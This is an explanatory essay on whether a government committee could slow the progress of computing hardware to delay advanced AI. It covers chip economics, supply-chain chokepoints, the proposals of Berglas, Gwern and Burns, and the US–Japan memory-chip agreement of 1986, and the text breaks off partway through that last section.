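# Could a government committee regulate the pace of computing hardware progress and Moore's law?

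## What Moore's law is and what a committee would have to control

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip with more of them can do more work, so the doubling has made computing power steadily cheaper since the 1960s. Computing power ("compute" for short) is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence, because companies train AI models by running huge numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast might therefore want a national or international government committee to slow hardware progress.

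Sceptics argue that no public body could slow Moore's law, because so many companies and countries profit from it. Even if one did, they add, it could not block every route to artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks), since better software might get there on existing chips. Advocates of compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips it needs, reply that chips are the easiest part of AI to regulate, because advanced chips are physical objects from a handful of factories and machines and are easier to count and withhold than code or ideas.

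Some of this disagreement comes from the word "hardware". Slowing the improvement of chips is different from limiting the number of chips, and Moore's law is strictly about improvement.

### What Moore predicted

The original prediction was mostly about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965), then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, reasoned that putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the package. But a more complex circuit is also more likely to contain a flaw, and past some point the losses outweigh the saving. So at any given time, some number of components per chip minimizes the cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, observed that it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975.

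The evidence for Moore's prediction was thin; the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry on the law describes a line through five points. According to another museum page, the prediction began as a way to interest customers in Fairchild's more complex circuits and only later became a guiding principle for the industry.

Ten years on, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, took the trend apart. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", mainly packing the components so that less silicon went to waste. Moore thought there was only about another factor of four to be had from cleverness, and so expected the pace to drop to a doubling every two years by the end of the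 decade. This is the version that people usually quote today. (The popular figure of 18 months came later, from memory chips whose capacity quadrupled every three years.)

Chipmakers move to finer lines in steps, and the industry calls each generation of chipmaking technology a node. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, explains that a new node traditionally shrank the smallest features by about 30%. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5, each component then needed about half the area. Nodes still have names such as "7 nanometres" or "3 nanometres", but these no longer give the size of any particular feature.

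None of this guarantees cheaper computing. Flamm's accounting makes the gap clear:

cost per component = (processing cost per area of silicon × area of the chip) ÷ components on the chip

Moore's law covers only the last term. If a chip with four times the components were also four times the size, or if processing it cost four times as much per square centimetre, each component would cost as much as before. In Flamm's stylised case, components per chip quadruple every three years, chip area doubles and processing cost per area stays constant, so the cost of a component halves every three years, a fall of 21% a year. Actual prices for memory chips and processors fell faster, by about 30% a year between 1974 and 1995.

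### Somebody has to pay for each doubling

Moore's law depends on continued research effort, and each doubling has become much harder to produce. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. It finds that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the work, research productivity in semiconductors falls by about 6.8% a year. At that rate it halves every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort every decade to keep the same pace.

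A committee could therefore slow Moore's law without forbidding anything, as long as research budgets stopped growing. If they froze today, and the 6.8% is taken at face value, the growth rate of density would halve within ten years, and a two-year doubling would become a four-year doubling. Progress would slow, but probably by less than this, because ideas presumably get harder to find with each doubling rather than with each year, and slower progress would use up the easy ideas more slowly.

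Factories have also become more expensive. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a fab (a factory that makes chips) doubles about every four years, and a leading-edge fab now costs well over $10 billion. Expensive fabs can still make cheap transistors because wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, have grown, and a larger share of the chips on them work. Flamm therefore treats the cost per area of good silicon as roughly constant through the 1980s and 1990s. But a firm can only make transistors cheaply in such a fab if it has enough orders to fill it, and few firms do. The cost of keeping up Moore's law is a large part of why so few companies are left at the leading edge, and compute governance relies on there being so few.

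### Four things to limit

A committee with a mandate to "slow hardware" would have to decide which of four quantities it meant.

| Quantity | Recent growth | Where a limit would bite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistor density | about 1.4× a year, if it doubles every two years | new nodes and the machines behind them |
| Price-performance (computation per dollar) of AI chips | 1.49× a year since 2023 | nodes, chip design and sellers' margins |
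| Compute sold each year | 2.5× a year since 2024 | fabs, memory and packaging plants |
| Total stock of AI compute | about 3× in 2025 | chip owners and data centres |

The growth rates for price-performance and compute sold come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The figure for the stock comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

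Density and price-performance are easy to confuse, but they can come apart. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists density as only one of three main sources of recent improvement, along with better chip architecture and less precise arithmetic. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. A committee with full control of lithography would have had no grip on that at all. (There is little room left to repeat the trick.)

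Performance per dollar also depends on what chipmakers charge. Nvidia's flagship AI chip of 2022, the H100, cost six times as much as its 2016 predecessor and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Much of the price of an Nvidia chip is margin. Epoch AI estimates that one of Google's own chips, the TPU v6e, delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold in late 2025. Part of that advantage comes from pricing, because Epoch values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and not at a market price. If Nvidia halved its prices, its chips would deliver twice the performance per dollar without any new transistor design, and no rule about nodes would prevent it.

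### Better chips or more chips?

A committee that stopped chips from improving would remove roughly 44% of the growth in AI compute, based on two rates from Epoch. The other 56% comes from buying more chips. The compute sold grows by 2.5× a year and compute per dollar by 1.49×, so spending grows by 2.5 ÷ 1.49 = 1.68×. This is close to Epoch's separate estimate that capital spending at the largest cloud companies grows by about 70% a year. Because growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar multiply, the fair way to divide the total between them is by logarithms, which gives better chips a share of ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.44.

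The 44% figure is uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for the improvement in price-performance runs from 36% to 66% a year, which puts better chips' share between a third and a bit over half. Over a longer period, price-performance has doubled about every 2.5 years, and at that slower rate the share would be 30%.

The split also swings a lot from year to year, because price-performance moves in jumps when a new generation arrives. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures gives about $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025, in constant dollars, an increase of 63%. Over the same year the average dollar bought 91% more performance, as customers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For 2025 alone, then, better chips come out ahead, with 57% of the growth. In 2024 it was the other way round: spending roughly tripled while performance per dollar rose by 23%, so better chips account for only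 about 15%. (Epoch's coverage of 2023 is thinner, which exaggerates the jump in spending somewhat.)

Counting chips instead of dollars gives a very different result. Epoch AI's estimates by chip type add up to about 2.25 million AI chips sold in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.7 million a year later, a rise of just 20%. Sales measured in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its performance relative to an H100, rose from 1.36 million to 3.89 million. On this count, higher performance per chip accounts for more than four fifths of the growth. This is because the new chips are also bigger. A Blackwell chip joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, and Epoch prices it at $37,000, against $25,000 for an H100. A committee would have to set its quota in terms of performance, because a limit on the number of chips would encourage manufacturers to build larger ones.

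For the question of what a freeze on improvement would achieve, dollars seem the better guide, since a buyer who cannot get a better chip can spend the same money on more of the old ones. So suppose that price-performance had stopped improving at the end of 2025, while spending kept growing at 68% a year. By then the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, and since the stock had tripled in 2025, about 13 million of them were from that year. Ignoring the retirement of old chips, the total three years later would be:

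- about 340 million if sales continued to grow at 2.5× a year;
- about 140 million with frozen chips and growing spending;
- about 60 million with frozen chips and flat spending.

A complete halt to chip improvement would leave AI developers with less than half the compute they would otherwise have had by the end of 2028. The stock of compute would still grow sevenfold, and would reach 340 million about a year and a half late. Even if spending also stopped growing, the stock would triple because factories would keep producing chips.

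A real freeze would also change buyers' behaviour, though it is not obvious in which direction. They might spend less, since each new data centre would be a worse deal than they had hoped. But with no newer chips to replace them, the chips they bought would stay useful until they broke. At present the median AI chip drops out of frontier training about 3.9 years after release, because newer ones do the work more cheaply.

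The largest training runs depend even less on better chips. Their compute has grown by 5× a year since 2020, and on the same logarithmic scale, a 1.49× annual improvement in chips accounts for only a quarter of that growth. The rest comes from using more chips and running them for longer. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. A lab could therefore multiply its own compute for some years by outbidding other users, even if the world total were fixed. None of these figures include algorithmic progress, meaning software improvements that get the same capability from less compute.

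I would not conclude from this that Moore's law is irrelevant to AI.

Spending on AI hardware and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and cannot keep growing by 70% a year for long. Chip improvement has no such budget limit. If it continued at 49% a year, a dollar would buy more than 50 times as much computing after ten years. A freeze on improvement would have little effect in its first years and a large effect later, whereas a limit on chip production would have an effect almost at once.

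### From design to data centre

To limit output, a committee would have to act somewhere along the supply chain, and some stages of that chain have very few firms. At the first stage, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips, using software from a few specialist firms such as Cadence and Synopsys. By late 2025 Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, and Google's were second, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*.

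Apart from Huawei, which relies on a separate manufacturing chain, these companies send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips. Most of its fabs are in Taiwan, though it is also building in Arizona, Japan and Germany. According to the think tank MacroPolo, TSMC makes 90% of the world's most advanced chips of all kinds.

TSMC in turn depends on EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them, and it gets their mirrors from a single supplier, the German optics firm Zeiss. According to MacroPolo, each machine costs over $150 million and takes 18 months to build. This is the narrowest chokepoint in the chain, meaning a step held by so few firms that whoever controls them controls the rest. Regulating it would take effect slowly,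 because blocking new machines would limit new fabs and future nodes, but TSMC could keep printing chips with the machines it already owns.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and made almost entirely by SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a single package, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. By late 2025, the main bottleneck was probably memory.

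These two later steps look like better places for a limit than the better-known lithography machines. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor silicon. Most of the rest of that silicon goes into products such as phones and ordinary computers. If a committee cut the output of leading-edge fabs, it would therefore mostly restrict products it didn't intend to limit and make many enemies, while AI companies could outbid other buyers for the remaining supply. A cap on packaging or high-bandwidth memory would fall almost entirely on AI.

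Ownership of finished chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data centres that house them are hard to hide. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and a gigawatt-scale site (roughly the power use of a million US homes) takes about two years to build. Customs records summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

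So the reply from compute governance is right about the number of firms, but it is less clear that one committee could give them all orders. An American body would have direct authority over Nvidia, Micron and most of the data centres, but the fabs are mainly in Taiwan, the lithography machines come from the Netherlands and use German mirrors, and most of the memory comes from South Korean companies. The United States would need either the consent of those governments or a way to pressure them, and neither would give it control over the chips that Huawei makes in China.

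## Proposals to slow Moore's law itself, and the objection that no regulator covers every path

The claim that governments cannot hold back AI predates any government's attempt to do so. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because advances in automation bring such large economic or military advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first." He argues from incentives and cites no historical cases, and the laws against thinking machines that he mentions come from fiction.

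The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a related argument in reply to Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, who wanted scientists to give up research on self-replicating technologies such as nanotechnology, which Joy called "relinquishment". In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) answered that nanotechnology was the inevitable result of a long trend toward miniaturization, which many separate projects were pursuing for different purposes. He argued that a ban would push the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people, and that it would be "economic suicide" for any country that observed it. Kurzweil later wrote that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress on all these fronts, and that even this would probably fail.

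Neither of them was writing about chip regulation in particular, but other sceptics have extended the argument to it. They think stopping all progress in computing would be at least as hard as stopping AGI research. AGI research may require a lot of spending before it brings any return, whereas spending a little more on ordinary computing nearly always buys something useful, even if it is only a few more processors in a box. So a country would never reach a natural point at which it was content to stop.

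### The argument in steps

Put together, the objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Better computing and better AI give an advantage to whoever has them.
2. A country or company that stops will therefore fall behind those that don't, so some will refuse to stop and others will cheat.
3. There are several routes to AGI, and closing one leaves the others open.
4. No authority short of a world government has power over everyone on every route.
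5. It only takes one success, anywhere.

Sceptics tend to go from the conclusion that no regulator can stop AGI for ever to the stronger conclusion that no regulator can delay it.

The modest conclusion follows fairly well. If AGI is possible, a ban has to hold everywhere and in every decade, and few laws have managed that. But the ambitious conclusion also requires some route outside the regulator's reach to be just as fast as the one the regulator closes. The fastest open route determines when AGI arrives. If a route that needs a lot of compute would take ten years and one that needs less would take fifteen, closing the first delays AGI by five years, even though the regulator has covered only one of the two.

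A regulator can also slow something that several routes need, which is better than closing them one at a time. Vinge's paper lists four ways superhuman intelligence might come about: computers that become intelligent, large networks that do, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge writes that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. His thirty-year forecast also rests mostly on the hardware trend, and he would have been surprised by an arrival before 2005 or after 2030. Anyone who accepts this forecast should expect slower hardware progress to delay superhuman intelligence.

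How long slowing Moore's law would delay AGI depends on how much more powerful computers still need to become. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where some participants thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, and others suspected that they might be ten billion times too weak. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, which take 20 years if chips double every two years and 40 years if a committee stretches the doubling time to four. A factor of ten billion takes 66 years at the normal pace and 133 at the slower one. But if existing chips are good enough for AGI, the delay could be close to zero, because programmers aren't waiting for better hardware.

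Sceptics who compare computing with AGI research can accept that restricting hardware should delay AGI, since more hardware lets programmers succeed with cruder and less efficient software. They object that nobody could get agreement on the restriction.

The premise about world government also looks too strong when the aim is delay. Ordinary regulators helped bring the American nuclear industry close to a halt without a police state. Utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, partly because of tighter safety rules and partly because demand grew slowly and competing fuels were cheaper. France and China kept building reactors, as Vinge would have predicted, but a country can build reactors with its own firms, whereas it currently has to get most of its leading-edge chips from one company in Taiwan. Kurzweil's picture of many independent projects does not fit leading-edge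 chipmaking.

Kurzweil also accepts some regulation. *Promise and Peril* endorses "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild, along with oversight by regulatory bodies. Kurzweil says he and Joy disagree about how broad a ban should be. By Kurzweil's standard, a ban on all chip progress would be far too broad, but a limit on one class of chips might be narrow enough.

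### Make the chips illegal

Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, accepted most of the sceptics' case but drew the opposite conclusion. Berglas's proposal, from around 2009, concedes that nobody can stop people from writing intelligent software. Once the field gets close, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could complete it. But nobody can build a powerful new chip in a garage, because it takes large investments, large teams and extremely precise machinery. Berglas therefore proposed a moratorium on faster computers that would make it illegal to build the chips, in order to deprive AI of computing power.

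Berglas had nuclear fuel in mind as a precedent. A crude atomic bomb is relatively easy to make with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but making those materials is much harder, so governments control the fuel. Berglas adds that nobody would welcome a safe, affordable plutonium-powered car as an answer to high petrol prices.

If a small team can finish building AI once the field is close, Berglas's moratorium has to begin before ordinary computers are powerful enough for it, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. A ban on faster chips would also leave factories free to make more of the existing ones, so to restrict the computing power available to AI, the moratorium would have to limit the number of chips as well as their quality.

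A survey by the researchers Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy reports that Berglas no longer believes that anyone can effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI. This change of mind is some evidence against the plan, though the survey does not give the reasons for it.

### Gwern's argument

*Slowing Moore's Law*, a 2012 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, makes the fullest case that progress in chips could be slowed. Gwern was mainly interested in delaying whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a working copy of it on a computer. Many people who had thought about such copies, also called uploads, considered them untrustworthy and dangerous. Others disagreed, and Gwern did not try to settle the matter.

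The argument starts from the claim that hardware affects which kind of AI arrives first. Proponents of brain emulation expect it to be fairly straightforward engineering once there is enough computing power. Estimates of the power required range from 10¹⁸ operations a second, if a simplified model of the brain's networks is enough, to 10⁴³, if the emulation has to simulate individual molecules. An AGI designed from scratch might need far less, if somebody finds efficient algorithms. Slower hardware progress therefore makes emulation less likely to come first, while slower software progress makes it more likely.

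The width of that range matters a great deal for a regulator. In the projections Gwern cites, supercomputers would reach the low figure by 2019 and the high one by 2111, which implies a doubling every 1.1 years. Halving that pace from 2019 would have delayed the second date to about 2200 but barely changed the first. Supercomputers actually passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022.

The assumption about designed AI has held up poorly, because developers built today's systems by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of compute, so this route also needs a lot of hardware. Slower chips would now hold back the kind of AI that Gwern hoped would come first, which works against Gwern's original plan but would help a committee that wants to delay AGI of any kind.

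The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed hardware with this more general aim in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thinks faster hardware is probably undesirable because it brings machine intelligence sooner, leaving less time to work out how to control it. It also lets less skilled programmers succeed and encourages brute-force methods whose results are hard to understand. It adds to the risk of a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that would allow a sudden jump in AI once the software or the law permitted it. Bostrom leaves the question open, since a well-designed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) could protect humanity from other dangers, and delay prolongs those dangers. His arguments concern whether slower hardware would be good, while most of *Slowing Moore's Law* is about whether anyone could bring it about.

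Gwern next argues that chipmaking draws on a vast number of materials and skills and supplies chips for every sort of product, but all of it passes through a few fabs. Fewer firms can make each new generation of chips. By 2012, some 20 manufacturers could make chips at the old 130-nanometre node, but only five could do so at 20 to 22 nanometres. Gwern compares the costs with those of the Manhattan Project, which came to $25–30 billion in 2012 money. One fab that TSMC was planning when Gwern wrote was projected to cost more than $26 billion.

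Gwern thinks the economics of chipmaking answer the objection that regulation would lead to many small, perhaps hidden, fabs. The objection assumes that big fabs are only slightly cheaper, but manufacturers in most industries make a product better and more cheaply the more of it they make, and this effect is particularly strong in chips. The general effect was already visible in the 1940s, when the builders of an early computer at Princeton found that mass-market vacuum tubes were often more reliable than tubes sold at premium prices for long life. Small fabs could not spread their costs over enough chips or build up the same experience. If regulation did drive the industry into small fabs, prices would rise and progress would slow, as the regulator intended.

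Hiding a fab would be very hard. Intel's Fab 11X has 400,000 square feet of cleanrooms, and a large plant can use around 60 megawatts of electricity and 40 miles of pipe for its purified water. Gwern contrasts this with illegal drugs, which small laboratories can make, often with century-old processes. Even counterfeit electronics mostly come from legitimate factories running extra shifts, so inspectors would have more reason to worry about unrecorded output from known fabs than about secret ones.

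Gwern concludes that states could regulate chip progress, either by ending research on new generations of chips or by closing the fabs. If research stopped, manufacturers could still save some money with existing processes, but these savings would soon run out. If the fabs closed, engineers would still know how to make the chips but could produce them only in small, very expensive batches. Gwern rejects the use of force, arguing at length that sabotage by small groups would fail, and is practically certain that no country will ever attack chip fabs to delay AGI. The United States declined to strike the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, even though that danger was far clearer.

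So any regulation would need the consent of the countries with fabs, and Gwern is also sceptical about getting it. In 2012 China seemed unlikely to join a Western plan, because its government's chief mandate was economic growth, it regarded international agreements as tools of a system stacked against it, and it felt entitled to do whatever the West had done during its own development. The chief designer of China's Loongson processor hoped to match Intel by about 2031. If that happened, the important fabs would no longer all be in countries friendly to the United States.

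### Sixty steady years

Gwern argues that the long record of Moore's law is little evidence that it can't be slowed, because in sixty years nobody had seriously tried. People who doubt that anyone could slow it often point out that it has survived recessions, changes of technology and the failure of many firms. But over that period governments subsidized research, because computers were an advantage in the Cold War and later a mainstay of the American economy, and there was no major war in the countries that made the chips. Surviving a nuclear war, or a legal assault like the one on file-sharing, would be better evidence that Moore's law is robust.

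This seems right, because a trend that everybody is working to sustain is little evidence of what would happen if somebody tried to slow it. But the point only rebuts a bad argument made by the sceptics, and is not a good argument that regulators could succeed.

As positive evidence, Gwern cites Ming China, which ended its great sea voyages in the fifteenth century, and Tokugawa Japan, which suppressed firearms. Both examples are awkward because each government could act alone while it faced little competition, and foreigners with better ships and guns arrived later. The two cases show that a determined state can hold back a technology at home for a long time, but also that it may fall behind foreign rivals as a result, as Vinge described.

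Accidents offer more recent evidence. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit factories that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. The price of hard drive storage had been halving every year or so, a trend similar to Moore's law, but after the floods it roughly doubled. Gwern estimated that the floods had set the trend back by two years.

After the factories were working again, storage prices recovered more slowly than either Gwern or critics of the essay had predicted. The critics expected prices to return to the old trend, because research had continued in the meantime. Gwern expected the old rate of improvement to resume from the new, worse level, with no catching up. On Gwern's forecast, a dollar should have bought about 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought 33. Over the last 17 months of that period, storage per dollar grew by roughly 32% a year, when the old trend would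 have doubled it.

Two other changes in those years could each explain the slower price cuts without any flood, so the price data don't establish that a brief interruption can slow a technology permanently. The industry was merging, from scores of manufacturers down to three, and buyers were moving from desktop computers to tablets. The same doubt applies to an earlier case. In 1993 an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan removed most of the world's supply of a resin used in memory chips, and prices jumped within weeks. The resulting shortage lasted until the end of 1995, but according to an industry analyst whom Gwern quotes, the industry had identified plenty of alternatives to the resin within a week, and the shortage lasted as long as it did for other reasons.

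These accidents are good evidence that a supply cut raises prices quickly, but weak evidence that it changes the long-run pace of hardware progress. They also differ from regulation because every manufacturer tries to recover after a flood, whereas a committee could keep the restriction in place.

### Is nuclear non-proliferation a good model?

Gwern's most hopeful precedent, like Berglas's, is nuclear weapons. In the 1940s many people assumed the bomb would spread to country after country. More than sixty years later Gwern counted eight nuclear powers (the usual count is nine), and several countries had given up their weapons or their programmes.

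Gwern thinks chip progress should be even easier to suppress, because Moore's law requires constant improvement. North Korea has built nuclear bombs, but those are old technology. To match the pace of Moore's law, it would have to double their explosive yield every 18 months. Starting from 50 kilotons, it would have to match the largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Union's 50-megaton Tsar Bomba, after ten doublings, or 15 years, and then keep going. Countries that develop nuclear weapons late tend to build crude ones, and none has surpassed the American and Russian designs.

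Early critics of the essay accepted that the engineering would be harder than for a bomb, but objected on political grounds. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. Those five dominated the world militarily and had an immediate interest in keeping others out. Many of the countries best placed to build their own bombs were American allies, already protected by American nuclear weapons. A treaty to end Moore's law would offer none of these incentives. Every country that signed would give up better computers, including countries that only buy them, so the negotiations would look more like those on carbon emissions.

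Gwern replied that a country that did not cooperate would gain less than it seems. Chips are small and interchangeable, and most of their value goes to the people who use them, whereas a bomb stays with the state that built it. A country such as China would also need decades to catch up if it could not buy from any of the specialised foreign suppliers.

The critics have the stronger political argument, and it can be extended. The nuclear treaty preserved the lead of the countries that were ahead, whereas a freeze on chip improvement would slowly erase such a lead, because other countries could catch up while the leaders could not advance. The United States and Taiwan would therefore have more to lose than most. They might prefer an arrangement that restricted only other countries' chips, which would be much closer to the nuclear treaty but would not slow Moore's law.

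The technical half of the nuclear analogy also has a gap. Gwern shows that a lone country would struggle to keep Moore's law going, but a lone country trying to build AGI would not need to. It would only need good software and enough chips of some existing kind. In nuclear terms, a crude bomb might be enough. The analogy is therefore much stronger evidence that governments could slow chip progress than that they could close every path to AGI.

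### A speed limit for the sake of energy

*Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips* (Burns, 2024) proposes a limit on how densely manufacturers may pack transistors, mainly to save energy rather than out of worry about AGI. Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which is harder to remove when the transistors are closer together. For decades smaller transistors also used proportionately less power, which limited the heat. When that stopped, manufacturers needed ever more elaborate fans, pipes, pastes and liquid coolants. Burns would replace the pursuit of density with "computational sufficiency", meaning as much computing as society needs and no more.

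This route is more politically promising than it may seem, because governments already regulate energy use, and a committee with an energy mandate would not have to persuade anyone that AGI is dangerous or even possible. Burns points out that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose the estimated energy consumption of their models. But Burns doesn't say what the limit should be or how to enforce it, and expects the details to emerge through regulation.

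The energy argument has a serious weakness because packing transistors more densely has also made chips more efficient, as Burns acknowledges. The number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009, and every 2.29 years after that. At the slower rate, efficiency improves about twentyfold in a decade. If density was responsible for all of that gain, freezing it for ten years would leave each computation using about twenty times as much electricity as it otherwise would. That is an upper bound, since better designs would help, and Burns suspects that an industry that had aimed at efficiency from the start would have found other ways to achieve it. The limit would save energy only if people responded by doing much less computing. An AI regulator might welcome that outcome, but someone who only wanted to reduce electricity use would do better to tax electricity.

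Burns also hopes that a density limit would cut costs and open the market to new firms. It probably would, but that would make compute harder to govern. If the most advanced chips stopped improving, the equipment to make them would get cheaper, the know-how would spread, and firms that had dropped out because of rising costs could catch up. The same is true of Gwern's proposal and any other freeze on improvement. A committee that stopped Moore's law would have been able to do so because there were few fabs, but it would then have to regulate a larger industry every year.

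### What slower chips would cost

Gwern acknowledges that a limit on chip progress would put a floor under the price of computing. This would most hurt cheap uses, such as the small processors inside everyday devices, and sales to poor countries. Many businesses have also made plans that depend on Moore's law continuing. "Poverty kills, and any delay in economic growth also kills," Gwern writes. Gwern assumes for the sake of argument that someone has shown the benefits would outweigh these harms, and considers only whether the policy would work.

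An earlier slowdown in one of Moore's law's benefits gives some idea of how much economic harm a deliberate slowdown might do. Around 2004, manufacturers could no longer keep raising the speed of a single processor without overheating it. The number of transistors kept growing, but manufacturers used them to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Software benefited only if programmers could divide its work into parts that ran side by side. The economist Neil Thompson's *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2017) compared firms whose software suited the new chips with firms whose software did not. Each standard deviation of mismatch reduced a firm's productivity growth by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year.

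Over ten years, this would leave a firm about 6% less productive than it would otherwise have been. A loss of that size across a whole economy would be far bigger than the budget of any conceivable regulator. But Thompson's figure is a difference between firms, so it does not give the loss for the economy as a whole. It may be too low for a real freeze, because even the badly placed firms still got some benefit from new chips. It may also be too high, because a freeze announced years in advance would give firms time to rewrite their software, whereas the change in the mid-2000s took many of them by surprise.

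The same episode gives some support to the objection that no regulator covers every path. When progress on single processors stalled, the industry moved to chips that do many things at once. Burns notes that graphics processors had an advantage because they pack their transistors less tightly than ordinary processors and so concentrate less heat, and that Bitcoin mining and then AI gave them new uses. A limit on only one measure of performance could easily lead engineers, similarly, to improve whatever the rules left out.

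Most of the harms that Gwern lists come from slowing all chips. A policy aimed at a few AI developers would also harm makers of washing machines and buyers of cheap phones in poor countries. Limiting only AI chips would spare them and leave Moore's law in place for other chips.

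## The US–Japan chip agreement of 1986

From 1986 to 1991, the governments of the United States and Japan propped up the price of memory chips. The US government wanted to protect American chipmakers from cheap Japanese imports, and the Japanese government wanted to avoid American tariffs. Neither wanted to slow chip progress, but a Japanese ministry got private firms to make fewer chips than they would have chosen to, which is much of what a committee regulating computing hardware would have to do.

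The dispute was mostly about DRAM (dynamic random access memory), the chips that hold a computer's working data. One maker's DRAM is nearly interchangeable with another's, so makers compete mainly on price. Each generation stores four times as much as the one before. The relevant generations were the 64K (about 65,000 bits), the 256K and the 1M.

### The dumping complaints

The price of a 256K memory chip fell from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by mid-1985, because computer sales dipped just after chipmakers, especially in Japan, had built a lot of new capacity. According to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), Intel, Motorola and two other American firms stopped making DRAM and another went bankrupt, which left Texas Instruments and Micron as the only American firms still making it for sale to other companies. The trade publication Tech Monitor put the 1985–86 losses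 at $2 billion for American memory makers and a reported $4 billion for their Japanese competitors.

American firms accused Japanese firms of dumping, which in American trade law means selling imports below "fair value". For these chips, the Commerce Department calculated fair value as estimated production costs plus a profit of at least 8%. Micron complained about 64K chips in June 1985. In December the department opened its own case on DRAM of 256K and above, including generations not yet on the market, and it later announced preliminary dumping margins of 20% to 109%.

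This test catches a lot of ordinary competition. The industry's rule of thumb was that unit costs fall by 28% with every doubling of a chip's cumulative output. Flamm (1993), in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*, modelled a market where costs fall with cumulative output in this way and found that prices drop below average cost for part of a chip's life even if no firm is trying to drive out a rival. But the duties would take effect automatically unless the two governments settled, so Japan had to negotiate even if the accusation was unfair.

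Japan had also given way before. In early 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) advised chipmakers to hold back exports, and the US price of a 64K chip suddenly doubled. A few months later the US Justice Department began investigating whether the Japanese had formed a cartel to keep prices up.

### Price floors and "guidance"

Under the agreement the two governments signed in September 1986, the Commerce Department set a minimum American price each quarter for each Japanese maker's DRAM. The floors differed between companies so that an efficient maker could still charge less. The department based them on each maker's costs from two quarters earlier, which in this industry are usually higher than current costs. By late September, after the first floors came out, the American price of a 256K chip had almost doubled. The department used better data for the next quarter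 and lowered the floors.

Price floors in the United States alone would have left American computer makers paying more for memory than their foreign rivals. The US government therefore wanted Japan to stop cheap sales in other countries too, but the agreement only committed Japan to "monitor" prices there. Both governments also declared, in the version sent to the body overseeing world trade rules, that they intended to avoid policies that stimulate "inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity" (GATT, *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States*, 1986).

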